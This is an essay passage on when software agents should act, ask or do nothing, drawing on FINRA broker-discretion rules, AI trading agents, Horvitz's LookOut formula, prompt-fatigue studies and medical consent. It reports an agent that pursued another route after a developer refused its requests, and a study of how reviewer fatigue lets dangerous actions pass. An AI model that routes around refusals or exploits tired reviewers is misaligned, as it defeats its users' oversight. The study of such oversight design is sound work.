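Under an exception in Rule 3260, a broker needs no written authorization to choose the time and price of an order for a definite amount of a specified security. Suppose a customer calls her broker at 10 a.m. and says, "Buy 100 shares of X today, when you think the price is right." The shares cost $40. The broker expects a dip, waits, and buys at $38 that afternoon without calling her again. The exception applies because she specified the stock and the number of shares.

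The customer has to choose the security (X), the amount (100 shares) and the direction (buy) herself. If the broker buys 150 shares because $38 is a good price, he has chosen the amount. If he buys shares in a competitor of X because they look cheaper, he has chosen the security. Either trade would need written discretion or another call, even if the customer would be pleased with the result.

The broker's permission to choose the time or price lasts only until the end of the business day on which the customer gave it. If the price doesn't dip until the next morning, he has to call her again, unless she has extended the permission in a specific written statement that she signed and dated. (Institutional accounts have more room under certain standing orders.) The time limit makes sense because the customer based her decision on Monday's news, and by Wednesday the company may have reported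 a loss. The broker must also note on the order ticket that he used his judgment about time or price.

Now suppose she says, "Buy something good in energy." The broker may not act on this order without written discretionary authority, because he would have to choose the company and the number of shares. Even if she named a sum of $4,000, he would still be choosing the company. Without that authority, he can ask, "How about 100 shares of X?" and wait for her yes, which need not be in writing.

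The energy order is hard to explain if the rule's purpose is to find out what the customer wants, because she had already said that she wanted the broker to choose. Under the Restatement's test he would have a good claim to actual authority, and agency law might bind her to the purchase even while FINRA disciplined him for making it. Rule 3260 therefore makes brokers ask some questions whose answers they already know. Even if he is 99% sure that she would approve of X, he may still have to call. In the terms used earlier, regulators have accepted needless interruptions in exchange for fewer unauthorized acts, and they have done it by setting the ask threshold themselves instead of leaving it to the broker.

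### Accounts that a broker controls in fact

Written authorization shows who is supposed to make the decisions in an account, but a broker without it can still end up making all of them. *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978), a much-cited federal district court ruling from Michigan, distinguishes accounts by who actually makes the decisions.

In an ordinary account, where the customer approves each trade, the court limited the broker's duties to the individual transaction. He must study an investment before recommending it, explain the risks, disclose any personal interest, tell the truth about important facts, get the customer's authorization before he trades, and carry out orders promptly. Once a trade is complete, he has no duty to keep watching the market for her. His duties are much broader in a discretionary account, where he must manage the account according to the customer's needs and objectives,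 follow developments that affect it, report every trade, and explain the risks of his general approach.

The court also described a hybrid account, in which the customer formally makes the decisions but the broker has in fact taken control. The broker then owes her the same duties as if she had granted him discretion from the beginning. To decide whether a broker has taken control, courts consider the customer's age, education and investment experience, whether she and the broker are personally close, how many trades he made without prior approval, and how often they discuss the account. For example, a recent widow who agrees to whatever her late husband's broker proposes probably does not control her account.

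Under *Leib*, a broker who in fact controls a customer's account owes her more duties, but that control doesn't let him presume her consent to trades.

In an extreme case in 2017, a FINRA hearing panel found that the broker Hank Werner had churned the accounts of an elderly blind widow. He made hundreds of trades in her accounts over roughly two years and collected more than $200,000 in commissions, while she lost money. The panel barred him from the industry, fined him and ordered him to pay her more than $150,000 in restitution.

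### When the customer sees the trade and says nothing

Brokers must send customers a confirmation of each trade. Suppose a broker buys shares for a customer without asking her. She receives the confirmation two days later and does nothing. Three months later the shares have lost a third of their value, and she complains. The firm will reply that she ratified the purchase by keeping quiet.

The firm can reasonably argue that if silence never counted as approval, a customer could wait to see how an unauthorized purchase turned out, keep it if it rose and make the firm bear the loss if it fell. Partly for this reason, account agreements often give customers a fixed number of days to object. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* allows ratification by silence when the silence justifies a reasonable assumption that the person consents, but she generally must have known the material facts.

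A customer's silence after a trade confirmation may not mean that she approved the trade. She may not have opened the envelope, or she may have mistaken the purchase for one she had discussed months before. She may also have noticed it and assumed that brokers are allowed to buy without asking. A confirmation lists the security, the amount and the price, but not the rule that the broker should have asked first. Werner's customer could not have read a paper confirmation by herself. Silence is better evidence of approval if the customer trades often, reads her statements and has objected to other trades in the past.

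A customer's valid ratification of a trade only decides who bears the loss. It does not retroactively make the trade permitted, because Rule 3260 requires *prior* written authorization.

FINRA lets firms treat silence as consent in a few situations, under strict conditions. Under Rule 3260, a firm may move customers from one money market fund (a fund that holds safe, short-term debt) to another unless they object, but only in circumstances such as a merger of funds. It must first send them a prospectus and a comparison of the funds' fees and investment objectives, then wait at least 30 days. Mondaq's *FINRA Notice 26-03* describes the 2026 guidance on moving whole groups of accounts between firms, for example when a brokerage closes. Since April 1, 2026, firms have no longer needed FINRA staff to clear the letters to customers first, but they should rely on silence only where getting everyone's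 explicit consent is impracticable. They must explain the move in plain English and normally give 30 days' notice. Brokers who change employers can't rely on silence to take their customers with them.

In all of these cases the customer hears about the change before it happens, has a month to stop it, and ends up with something close to what she had. But a trade confirmation arrives after the purchase. An AI agent's message "I bought this for you, tell me if that's a problem" also arrives after the purchase, so the user's silence is about as weak a sign of permission as a customer's silence after a trade confirmation.

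### AI agents with brokerage accounts

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI, which warns that AI agents may act without human approval and "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. These suggestions create no new requirements, but FINRA holds that its existing rules are technology-neutral and still apply when firms use AI.

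Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A junior broker might learn on the job that a certain customer always says "get rid of it" when she is upset and never means it. Whether an inference about what a customer has authorized is reasonable depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. A model may have read a great deal about investing and still lack it, though one that keeps notes on its user over several years could acquire some.

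Brokerages have let AI agents trade without waiting for more specific rules. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage popular with small investors, let customers connect outside agents such as Claude to its trading system. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent may place trades only in a separate account that the customer opens for it, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood at first limited agents to buying shares and selling shares the customer owned, according to its *Trading with your agent*. The agent has one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order.

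Robinhood limits losses mainly by letting the agent trade only with the money in the separate account. This works better than instructing the agent to be careful, because the agent cannot trade with money it cannot reach. It doesn't protect the customer's privacy, which depends on what happens to the data the agent has read.

In September Robinhood went further and gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set up a Loop, which checks the market on a schedule and trades when certain conditions hold, or looks for opportunities overnight. She can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts writes that users can opt for a final confirmation before each trade, while Finder reports that approvals are on by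 default. The difference matters because many people never change default settings. According to Robinhood's help pages, an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to.

Other firms set different limits. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets assistants trade and pay within limits the user sets, and that the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to them. Charles Schwab, one of the largest American brokers, is more cautious. In October 2026 it described a trial with a single AI model. Schwab controls authentication and the model cannot move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.

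These limits mostly concern which account, which assets and how much money. Rule 3260 concerns whether the customer chose the trade, and Robinhood's sample instructions look rather different by that standard. The last column of this table gives a rough reading of how the rule would apply to a human broker.

| Instruction | What the customer fixed | Written discretion needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $200 of Ford stock | Security, amount, direction | No |
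| Buy $100 of ROAR each time it falls 2% in a day | All three, plus the trigger, but no end date or total | Probably not, though she should set both |
| Rebalance to 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI | Both securities, with amounts and directions that follow by arithmetic | Probably not |
| Build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain | A theme | Yes |

Like "something good in energy", the portfolio instruction leaves the choice of securities to whoever carries it out. A human broker would need a signed authorization and a manager's acceptance before acting on it, and his firm would have to approve each order promptly after he entered it. A Robinhood customer can give the same instruction to an agent after opening an account online. According to Robinhood's announcement of the service (Robinhood, 2026), customers authorize outside agents to trade for them by creating the account.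 This is written permission of a sort, but it covers every strategy and names no individual, and Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

The legal explanation is that Rule 3260 binds brokerage firms and their registered brokers. When a customer connects her own agent, the firm can say that she is trading through a tool and making all the decisions herself. That is harder to defend when the brokerage offers the agent in its own app. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that acting on their suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works for suggestions, which leave the customer to place the order, but an agent can also place the order itself while she sleeps.

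Under the factors in *Leib*, an inexperienced customer who lets an agent make most of her trades without prior approval has in fact lost control of her account, whatever the terms of service say. But *Leib* places the resulting duties on a broker who took control. Here the firm says that it controls nothing, and the model cannot owe a duty, so nobody has clearly settled who owes those duties. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about brokers' responsibilities for agentic trading. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* summarizes, include how firms monitor AI used in trading and whether their controls match what they tell investors. An examination can reveal that they don't match, but it won't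 decide whose discretion an agent exercises.

### What would carry over to software

Expiry is the easiest feature to copy. Software can record when a user gave each instruction and let latitude about time and price lapse at the end of the day unless she has said otherwise. She would need to send one more message to renew it. Expiry would help with the Robinhood instruction to buy $100 of a share after every 2% fall. In a long decline, a human broker would probably call the customer by the fifth purchase, but the agent would keep buying for months on an instruction she may have forgotten.

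The requirement to fix the security, amount and direction also suits AI agents, since a program can check an order against those fields before sending it and catch, for example, a purchase of 150 shares when the user wrote 100. The requirement to name the individual is harder to apply. A customer who signs for one broker has judged that person, but an AI company may replace the model behind an agent with a new version that behaves differently. A reasonable equivalent would be to tell the user about the change and ask for permission again before the new model exercises any wide discretion.

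An AI agent's trades are easier to review in that the agent leaves a more complete record of instructions and actions than a phone call does. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer told her agent with what the agent did, which would settle many disputes like the one about Monday's chat. But Roberts gives nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform, from somewhat over 150,000 accounts, or about 200 per account. Most of these can hardly be trades, since Finder reports $1.6 billion of agent trading in total, which would be about $53 per transaction even if all of it had taken place in one day. Still, even a small share of them would be too many for managers to approve one by one, as Rule 3260 requires for discretionary orders. Software could do the checking, provided that it doesn't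 misread the request in the same way as the agent.

Notifications are a poor replacement. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood alerts the customer to each trade on her phone and lets her cut the agent off at any time. But a customer who wakes up to 40 notifications from an overnight Loop is in the same position as a broker's customer who has left a drawer of trade confirmations unopened.

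The requirement that a firm accept the account does not apply to AI agents unless a company chooses to adopt it. In a traditional discretionary account, a manager signs to approve the arrangement, and the firm is responsible for reviewing the account afterward. Robinhood's customers accept all the risk of their agents' trades. The customer gives the same permission in both cases, but in a traditional account the firm, which also has something to lose, must agree that the delegation is sensible.

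Punishment is the part of these rules that depends most on the broker being human. FINRA could bar Werner so that he could not do the same to another widow, and other brokers could see what happened to him. A model has no licence to lose, but its developer can correct it, and a correction may reach every copy at once, which FINRA cannot do with brokers. The developer must first learn of the fault and want to fix it, though. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a finance conference that firms need people who are accountable for the results of AI, and that this will matter more as systems become more autonomous. When a customer brings her own agent, it is hard to say which firm would have to provide those people.

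Applying Rule 3260 in full would often be excessive outside finance. If the Lisbon user tells her assistant to find her a decent hotel near the conference for under 150 euros a night, she has left the choice of hotel to it, and most people would be annoyed to have to sign a form. The strict rule makes sense for brokers because they earn more by trading more. It would also make sense for a travel assistant if hotels paid its operator for bookings. In that case, the user should name the hotel, or at least approve it, before the assistant pays.

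## When software should act, ask or do nothing: Horvitz's LookOut

FINRA's rules specify when brokers must ask for permission. Software designers rarely have such a rule, so they must decide how sure a program should be before it acts without asking. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a way to calculate this. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated it with LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook.

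When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns to sort messages from labelled examples, trained on about 1,000 emails. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in between, LookOut asked whether she wanted help, and if it was high, LookOut opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment. To find the right date, it could work out that "tomorrow" in an email sent yesterday meant today.

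Horvitz also limited the damage from wrong guesses. The user could correct the draft, and nothing became final until she saved it. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. Horvitz wanted it to have the manners of a "courteous butler". It gave her time to read a message before offering help, and more time for longer messages, because his tests had found that people wanted this. If she ignored a question, it withdrew.

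### Horvitz's formula

Horvitz starts from four outcomes. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, called its *utility*. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the *expected utility* of acting is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

p × (utility of acting when she wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when she doesn't)

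The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking have the same form. The program should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The numbers below are invented.

| | She wants it | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If p is 0.5, acting scores 0.70, asking 0.80 and doing nothing 0.60, so the program should ask. If p is 0.9, acting scores highest, at 0.94. If p is 0.1, doing nothing scores highest, at 0.76. Doing nothing and asking tie when p is about 0.17, and asking and acting tie when p is 0.75. These two values of p are Horvitz's thresholds, and the upper one is the ask threshold.

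The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window bothers a user more when she is deep in other work, which raises the probability threshold for acting. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse for her, which lowers the threshold.

### The same rule in dollars

The calculation is easier to apply with money in place of abstract utilities. Let p again be the chance that the user wants the action, B its benefit if she wants it, H the harm if she doesn't, and q the cost of a question, meaning her time and irritation. Assume for now that she reads every question and answers it correctly, and that wanting an action is the same as permitting it. Compared with doing nothing, the options are then worth:

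- Acting: pB − (1 − p)H
- Asking: pB − q

Asking brings the benefit whenever she says yes and avoids the harm whenever she says no, but it always costs q.

Acting is better than asking when pB − (1 − p)H > pB − q. Cancelling pB from both sides leaves (1 − p)H < q, so the agent should act without asking only if p > 1 − q/H. Asking is better than doing nothing when pB > q.

Because B drops out, the usefulness of an action doesn't affect whether the agent should ask first. Even if travel insurance would help the user a lot, that doesn't justify an assistant skipping the question about it. The benefit matters only in deciding whether to raise the subject at all.

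If a question costs $0.50, the ask threshold depends on the harm as follows:

| Harm if unwanted (H) | Ask threshold |
|---|---|
| $5 | 0.90 |
| $50 | 0.99 |
| $500 | 0.999 |

If the harm is smaller than the cost of the question, as with a calendar entry that takes one click to delete, asking is never worth it. (Whether a riskier choice needs clearer consent is also an old dispute in medical ethics.)

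Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Their method asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the burden on the user. They criticize the common practice of asking whenever a model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because it ignores the stakes. In their tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in a game about animals, so 90% confidence should not be enough for both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It can also choose between questions with several possible answers, such as which of three flights to book.

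An undo button lowers H. Suppose an unwanted action costs $500 if it stands and $2 if the user reverses it. If she always notices in time, H is $2 and the ask threshold drops from 0.999 to 0.75. If she notices only nine times in ten, H is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $500, or about $52, and the threshold rises to 0.99. The button helps little with actions she is unlikely to notice, such as a changed setting. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts state whether the user can reverse the action and how, so that she knows which prompts to read carefully.

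### When the user approves without reading

Suppose the user catches an unwanted action only with probability c and otherwise approves it by mistake. Asking then prevents only a share c of the harm, so acting is better than asking when (1 − p)cH < q. This is the earlier rule when c is 1. If H is $5, the value of p above which acting is better falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when c is 0.5, and to zero when c is 0.1.

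An AI company could use this to argue that since users click "yes" anyway, it may as well remove the prompts and let the agent act. The argument fails because the inequality compares acting only with asking. Suppose the Lisbon assistant finds that switching to a stricter fare would save $5, and it is 95% sure its user would want that. If she doesn't, she loses $500. She is tired and catches only one unwanted action in a hundred. The expected results are:

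- Switching without asking: 0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $500 = a loss of $20.25
- Asking: the same sum, except that she prevents 1% of the harm and pays $0.50 for the question = a loss of $20.50
- Leaving the fare alone: $0

Acting beats asking by 25 cents, but both are much worse than doing nothing, so the assistant should leave the fare alone unless somebody can improve the question. If she caught 90% of unwanted switches, asking would gain her $1.75 on average. A designer might reach that rate by stating the price of the mistake in plain words, or by holding the switch until morning, when she is awake. A fare with a free cancellation period would reduce the harm of an unwanted switch. A low c justifies acting without asking only when acting also beats doing nothing, which usually means that the harm is small.

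How low c is in practice varies, but Yan found that people approved about 40% of the overreaching actions that per-action prompts showed them. An organization can measure its own figure by slipping known errors into the queue of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. It also recommends slowing the work down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds what the reviewers can handle. A person with one assistant can't add reviewers, so she needs fewer prompts or a delay.

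Prompt fatigue lowers c. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 possible actions of a coding agent, 83 of which Turan considered dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model scored most of them for risk, and a simulated reviewer checked those that scored above a cutoff. At first the reviewer caught every dangerous action it checked, but after 25 reviews its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the cutoff sent only 64% of the actions for review. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones.

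Turan describes these as modelling results. The reviewers were simulated, and the conclusion that extra prompts can reduce safety follows almost directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation makes it plausible that the best number of prompts is below the maximum, but it doesn't show what that number is for real users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reserving prompts for consequential actions, and treats how many to show as an open research question.

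Because of prompt fatigue, q should include how much a question weakens later ones, as well as the time it takes to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions for a task. It also penalizes the agent more for questions that demand a lot of the user or have little justification. A budget suits questions about preferences better than questions about permission. An agent that has used up its questions and then needs permission to delete something should stop, because running out of questions doesn't give it permission.

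### Checking in during a long task

LookOut made one decision per email, but the steps in a long task depend on each other. If an AI agent booking a trip picks the wrong date early on, the hotel and taxi bookings will be wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that Horvitz's model covers single events and does not extend to such tasks. They watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents that worked through whole tasks and reported at the end. In one trial, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4 although the screen showed July 9. When the result was wrong, participants typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, explained it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

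Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time a task is likely to take. Each check takes a few seconds, but if a check is skipped and something has gone wrong, the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. An agent that gets each step right 91% of the time has only about a 32% chance of getting 12 in a row right. In one example, the agent has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth, but not after the fourth.

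In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking video game. They took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the scheduled checks. Almost all of the time saved was on tasks with early mistakes, which the checks shortened by about 29%. The checks made little difference when the mistake came in the middle of a task, and they slightly lengthened tasks with a late mistake.

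Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted mistake, so the time saved would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model also includes only time, so an unwanted item in a shopping cart and an email to the wrong person are equally bad if the agent takes equally long to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

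Their checks are also about whether the work so far is correct, while a permission prompt is about whether the agent may take the next step. The user can correct a wrong date in a draft itinerary later, but she has to approve an unchangeable ticket before the agent pays for it. The Lisbon assistant would need both kinds of question, and could combine them by asking her to review the dates just before it buys the flight. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several theories, including Dong and colleagues' framework, imply that the timing of a question matters, but that none included measurements.

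### Where the numbers come from

An obvious objection to all of these formulas is that nobody knows p, so an agent has to estimate it. Its estimates are *calibrated* if the user wants about 95% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 95%, and likewise for other probabilities. Dong and colleagues' program asks a language model to state the probabilities, which doesn't guarantee that they are calibrated.

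How much an error in p matters depends on the size of the harm, H. Suppose the agent believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.85. If H is $5, the agent acts and causes an expected harm of $0.75 to avoid a question that costs $0.50, which is a small mistake. If H is $500, the agent needs a p above 0.999 to act, and confirming that its errors are that rare would take roughly 3,000 similar decisions without an error. No user makes that many $500 decisions with her assistant. Under the formula, then, the agent should in practice ask before risking serious harm, unless the user's own words settle the matter.

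An agent can improve its estimate by learning from the user's past decisions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that scores each proposed change to the code on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it affects, whether it concerns security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. Each new decision by the developer adjusts the weights. Some rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, are not part of the scoring. A separate part of the program enforces them whatever the model proposes. In their demonstration, changes that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but were listed in a summary for the developer to read afterwards. The agent stopped to ask only when a change scored below 0.20.

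If the score is read as the chance that the developer approves, the formula justifies a cutoff of 0.20 only when an unwanted change costs about $0.63, slightly more than the $0.50 cost of asking. That cutoff may be about right for a small edit she can quickly reverse, but it is far too low for a change to a live database. Reversibility seems to be the most important thing to add to Hedwig, which Shukla and colleagues say does not yet take it into account.

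The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 changes, using invented developer histories. For a cautious developer, another AI model judged that four of the changes needed a question. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, working from written instructions, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code none. The researchers ran each test once, without real users, so the results illustrate how Hedwig behaves but provide little evidence about whether developers would be better off with it.

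A developer may keep approving requests only out of fatigue, so a program that learns from these approvals may ask less often just when the developer is paying less attention. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help a little. A program may also misjudge refusals. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after the developer refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and it was unclear whether it still respected the limit. A program that scores the new route as an unrelated action may give a high p to something the user has just rejected.

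Harms are hard to quantify as well, and people may disagree about them. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles, and it rated 87 safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role. Turan also decided by hand how bad each kind of mistake was, counting the worst as 50 times as bad as a needless question.

Rough dollar estimates are often enough, though. If the true harm is $250 instead of $500, the threshold moves only from 0.999 to 0.998, and the agent should still ask in nearly every case. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves, so they didn't have to put a dollar value on each outcome. A user who tells her assistant to buy things only when it is 95% sure is still implicitly judging one unwanted purchase to be as bad as 20 questions. A settings page could show her that comparison and let her decide whether she agrees.

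### A predicted yes is not a yes

Correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as having permission. This objection, which underlies Pallikkathayil's example of the borrowed book, applies even to an agent that is perfectly calibrated and assigns accurate values to outcomes. A defender of the formula could not answer it by including the colleague's resentment in H, because the formula counts H only when she did not want the action, and the complaint here is that the agent acted without permission even though she did want it.

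Adding a term to the formula can account for the complaint. Let W be the wrong of acting without her permission, which the agent commits whether or not she would have agreed. Acting then beats asking only when (1 − p)H + W < q. If W is greater than q, asking is better even when p is 1. Rule 3260 treats the broker's choice of an energy company in roughly this way. When the Lisbon assistant compares fares, W is zero because the request to book a trip covers the comparison.

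Assigning a value to W would let an agent spend a user's money without permission whenever asking her was inconvenient enough. *Proactive Service Agents* avoids this by separating the agent's estimate of what the user wants from a record of what she has permitted. The record lists the actions, objects and purposes she has authorized, with expiry dates. It changes only when the system verifies that she has granted, altered or withdrawn a permission, so accepting a suggestion does not by itself add a permission. The agent chooses the best option from those the record allows.

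Such a record works well for payments and deletions. It works less well for implied authority, because the Lisbon user never went through a verified step to permit a calendar entry. Someone still has to judge what "book my trip" covers, and that judgment is uncertain, so it again involves probability. The relevant probability is now that her request included the step, which can be very different from the probability that she would agree to it. The assistant may be sure from her past trips that she would agree to insurance and still doubt that "book my trip" included buying it.

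LookOut could ignore this difference because its user had to save the appointment herself. An assistant that is nearly sure its user wants insurance, but has no authority to buy it, can likewise fill in the form and leave her to click the purchase button.

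## Does a riskier choice need clearer consent? The sliding scale in medicine

In Horvitz's calculation, the ask threshold rises with the harm of a wrong guess. Medicine has a similar idea. A nurse who offers to change a drowsy patient's bandage will do it if he nods, but if he says he wants to leave intensive care, she will want to know whether he understands what could happen. Bioethicists and judges have argued since the 1980s about whether this difference is justified and what should become stricter as the risk grows. Their argument matters for AI agents because "be more careful when more is at stake" can mean several things.

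*Decision capacity*, often called competence, is the set of abilities a person needs to make a particular decision for himself. These include telling the options apart, understanding their main consequences, judging those consequences by one's own values, and deciding accordingly (den Hartogh, 2015, *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*). People have these abilities to different degrees, but a hospital must decide whether a patient has capacity or not. That judgment determines whether he may make his own medical decisions or needs a surrogate (Fogal and Schwan, 2023, *Ditching decision-making capacity*). Doctors presume capacity until they have a reason to doubt it. They should judge it separately for each decision, because a man with dementia may be able to choose his meals but not manage his savings.

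### Drane's three levels

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, describes a patient called Joe, who needs a safe, straightforward operation to remove a cancer that doctors found early. In two articles published in 1984 and 1985, the American bioethicist James Drane proposed that how much a patient must understand before doctors can act on his choice should depend on how dangerous that choice is. Drane's model has three levels, and Joe's case can illustrate two of them.

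| Kind of choice | What the patient needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a safe, effective treatment | Awareness of his situation, and assent | Joe agrees to the operation |
| Choosing where the benefit is doubtful, the risk is real or there are good alternatives | Understanding of the options and their risks, and a choice based on it | A woman with chronic back pain chooses between surgery and a drug with side effects |
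| Making a dangerous choice that seems irrational to most people | Appreciation of what the choice means for his own life, with reasons he can give | Joe refuses the operation |

Joe can still refuse. If he explains that he nursed his brother through a similar operation and would rather risk going without surgery, he may well meet the highest standard, even if his reasons don't convince the surgeon. But he fails that standard if he says only that he doesn't like hospitals and can't say what will happen without surgery.

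The best-known defence of such a *sliding scale* comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argue that assessing capacity means balancing the patient's wellbeing against his interest in making his own decisions. A doctor can err by letting a patient harm himself through a choice he was unable to make, or by overruling a patient who was able to choose. When the choice is nearly harmless, the first mistake does little damage, so she should set a low standard for capacity. As the expected harm grows, protecting him matters more, so the standard should rise. They add that doctors' recommendations are usually in their patients' interests, so a refusal gives some reason to look more closely at the patient's capacity.

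On a sliding scale, a new estimate of the risk can change whether a patient is judged to have capacity, even if the patient hasn't changed. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. Then a speech and language therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other support may also have helped her, but the finding changed partly because the staff's estimate of the danger did.

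*Re T* (1992), a case in the English Court of Appeal, concerned a woman who refused a blood transfusion after a car accident, under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

### Able to consent but not to refuse

Suppose Joe is somewhat confused. He knows that he has cancer and that the operation would remove it, but he loses track when the surgeon describes what could happen without it. If he says yes, he only has to meet the lowest standard, which he does, so the surgeon operates. If he says no, he has to meet the highest standard, which he doesn't, so somebody else decides in his interest and the surgeon probably operates anyway. For a patient whose abilities fall between the two standards, the answer probably makes little difference to whether the surgeon operates.

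Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, a psychiatrist and a philosopher, objected in 1990 that the sliding scale mixes up two questions. They thought a doctor should first ask whether the patient is able to make this kind of decision, and then separately ask whether to respect his decision. If she overrules Joe because his choice is so harmful, she should say so instead of calling him incompetent.

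In 1991 the philosopher Mark Wicclair argued against setting different standards for accepting and refusing the same operation. Joe has to compare having the operation with not having it to choose sensibly, so he needs the same information whichever answer he gives. Wicclair also thought that the scale makes the promise to respect competent refusals nearly meaningless, because doctors may raise the standard whenever a refusal looks dangerous. The standard for agreement could also fall so low that doctors accept a yes from someone who has understood almost nothing.

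Ian Wilks defended the scale with the example of a moderately skilled acrobat, who seems competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. Pugh has a good answer to this appealing example. Walking a tightrope competently means not falling off, but a person can decide competently and still choose something dangerous, as people with full capacity do when they smoke or refuse transfusions.

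Rob Lawlor later revived Wilks's position using a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people "cake or death". Hardly anyone would assess the competence of a person who chose cake. Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker replied in 2022 that such intuitions do not explain why riskier choices should require more ability. A choice's risk often doesn't match its difficulty, since a choice between two dangerous options can be easy and a choice between two harmless ones can be hard. After a further exchange with a critic named Gray, the three tried to build an argument for the other side from the idea of quality of care in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022), and found it no more persuasive than the rest.

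That same year, Pickering and Newton-Howes wrote a paper with Young about an Englishwoman known as C. In 2015 a judge had found that C had the capacity to refuse kidney dialysis that would probably have saved her life. The three argued that possible harm does have a role in judging whether someone's abilities are sufficient. It is not obvious how this fits with the other paper, unless harm can count in some way other than by raising the standard.

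Some of the dispute is about what "capacity" means. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that took a side. Of the 17 that let outside factors help determine capacity, 16 supported a standard that rises with risk, while none of the nine that based capacity only on the person's own abilities did. The danger of a choice can't change capacity if the word means a patient's abilities, but it might if the word means enough ability for the patient's answer to be final.

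### A fixed standard with better evidence

On another reading, the standard stays the same, but the surgeon must be more certain that the patient meets it when the choice is riskier. Joe needs the same abilities to say yes as to say no, but the surgeon checks them more thoroughly if he says no. In Berens and Kim's count, 22 of the publications supported raising the standard itself, 12 supported raising only the evidence required, and seven supported neither. None of the critics of the sliding scale objected to raising only the evidence required.

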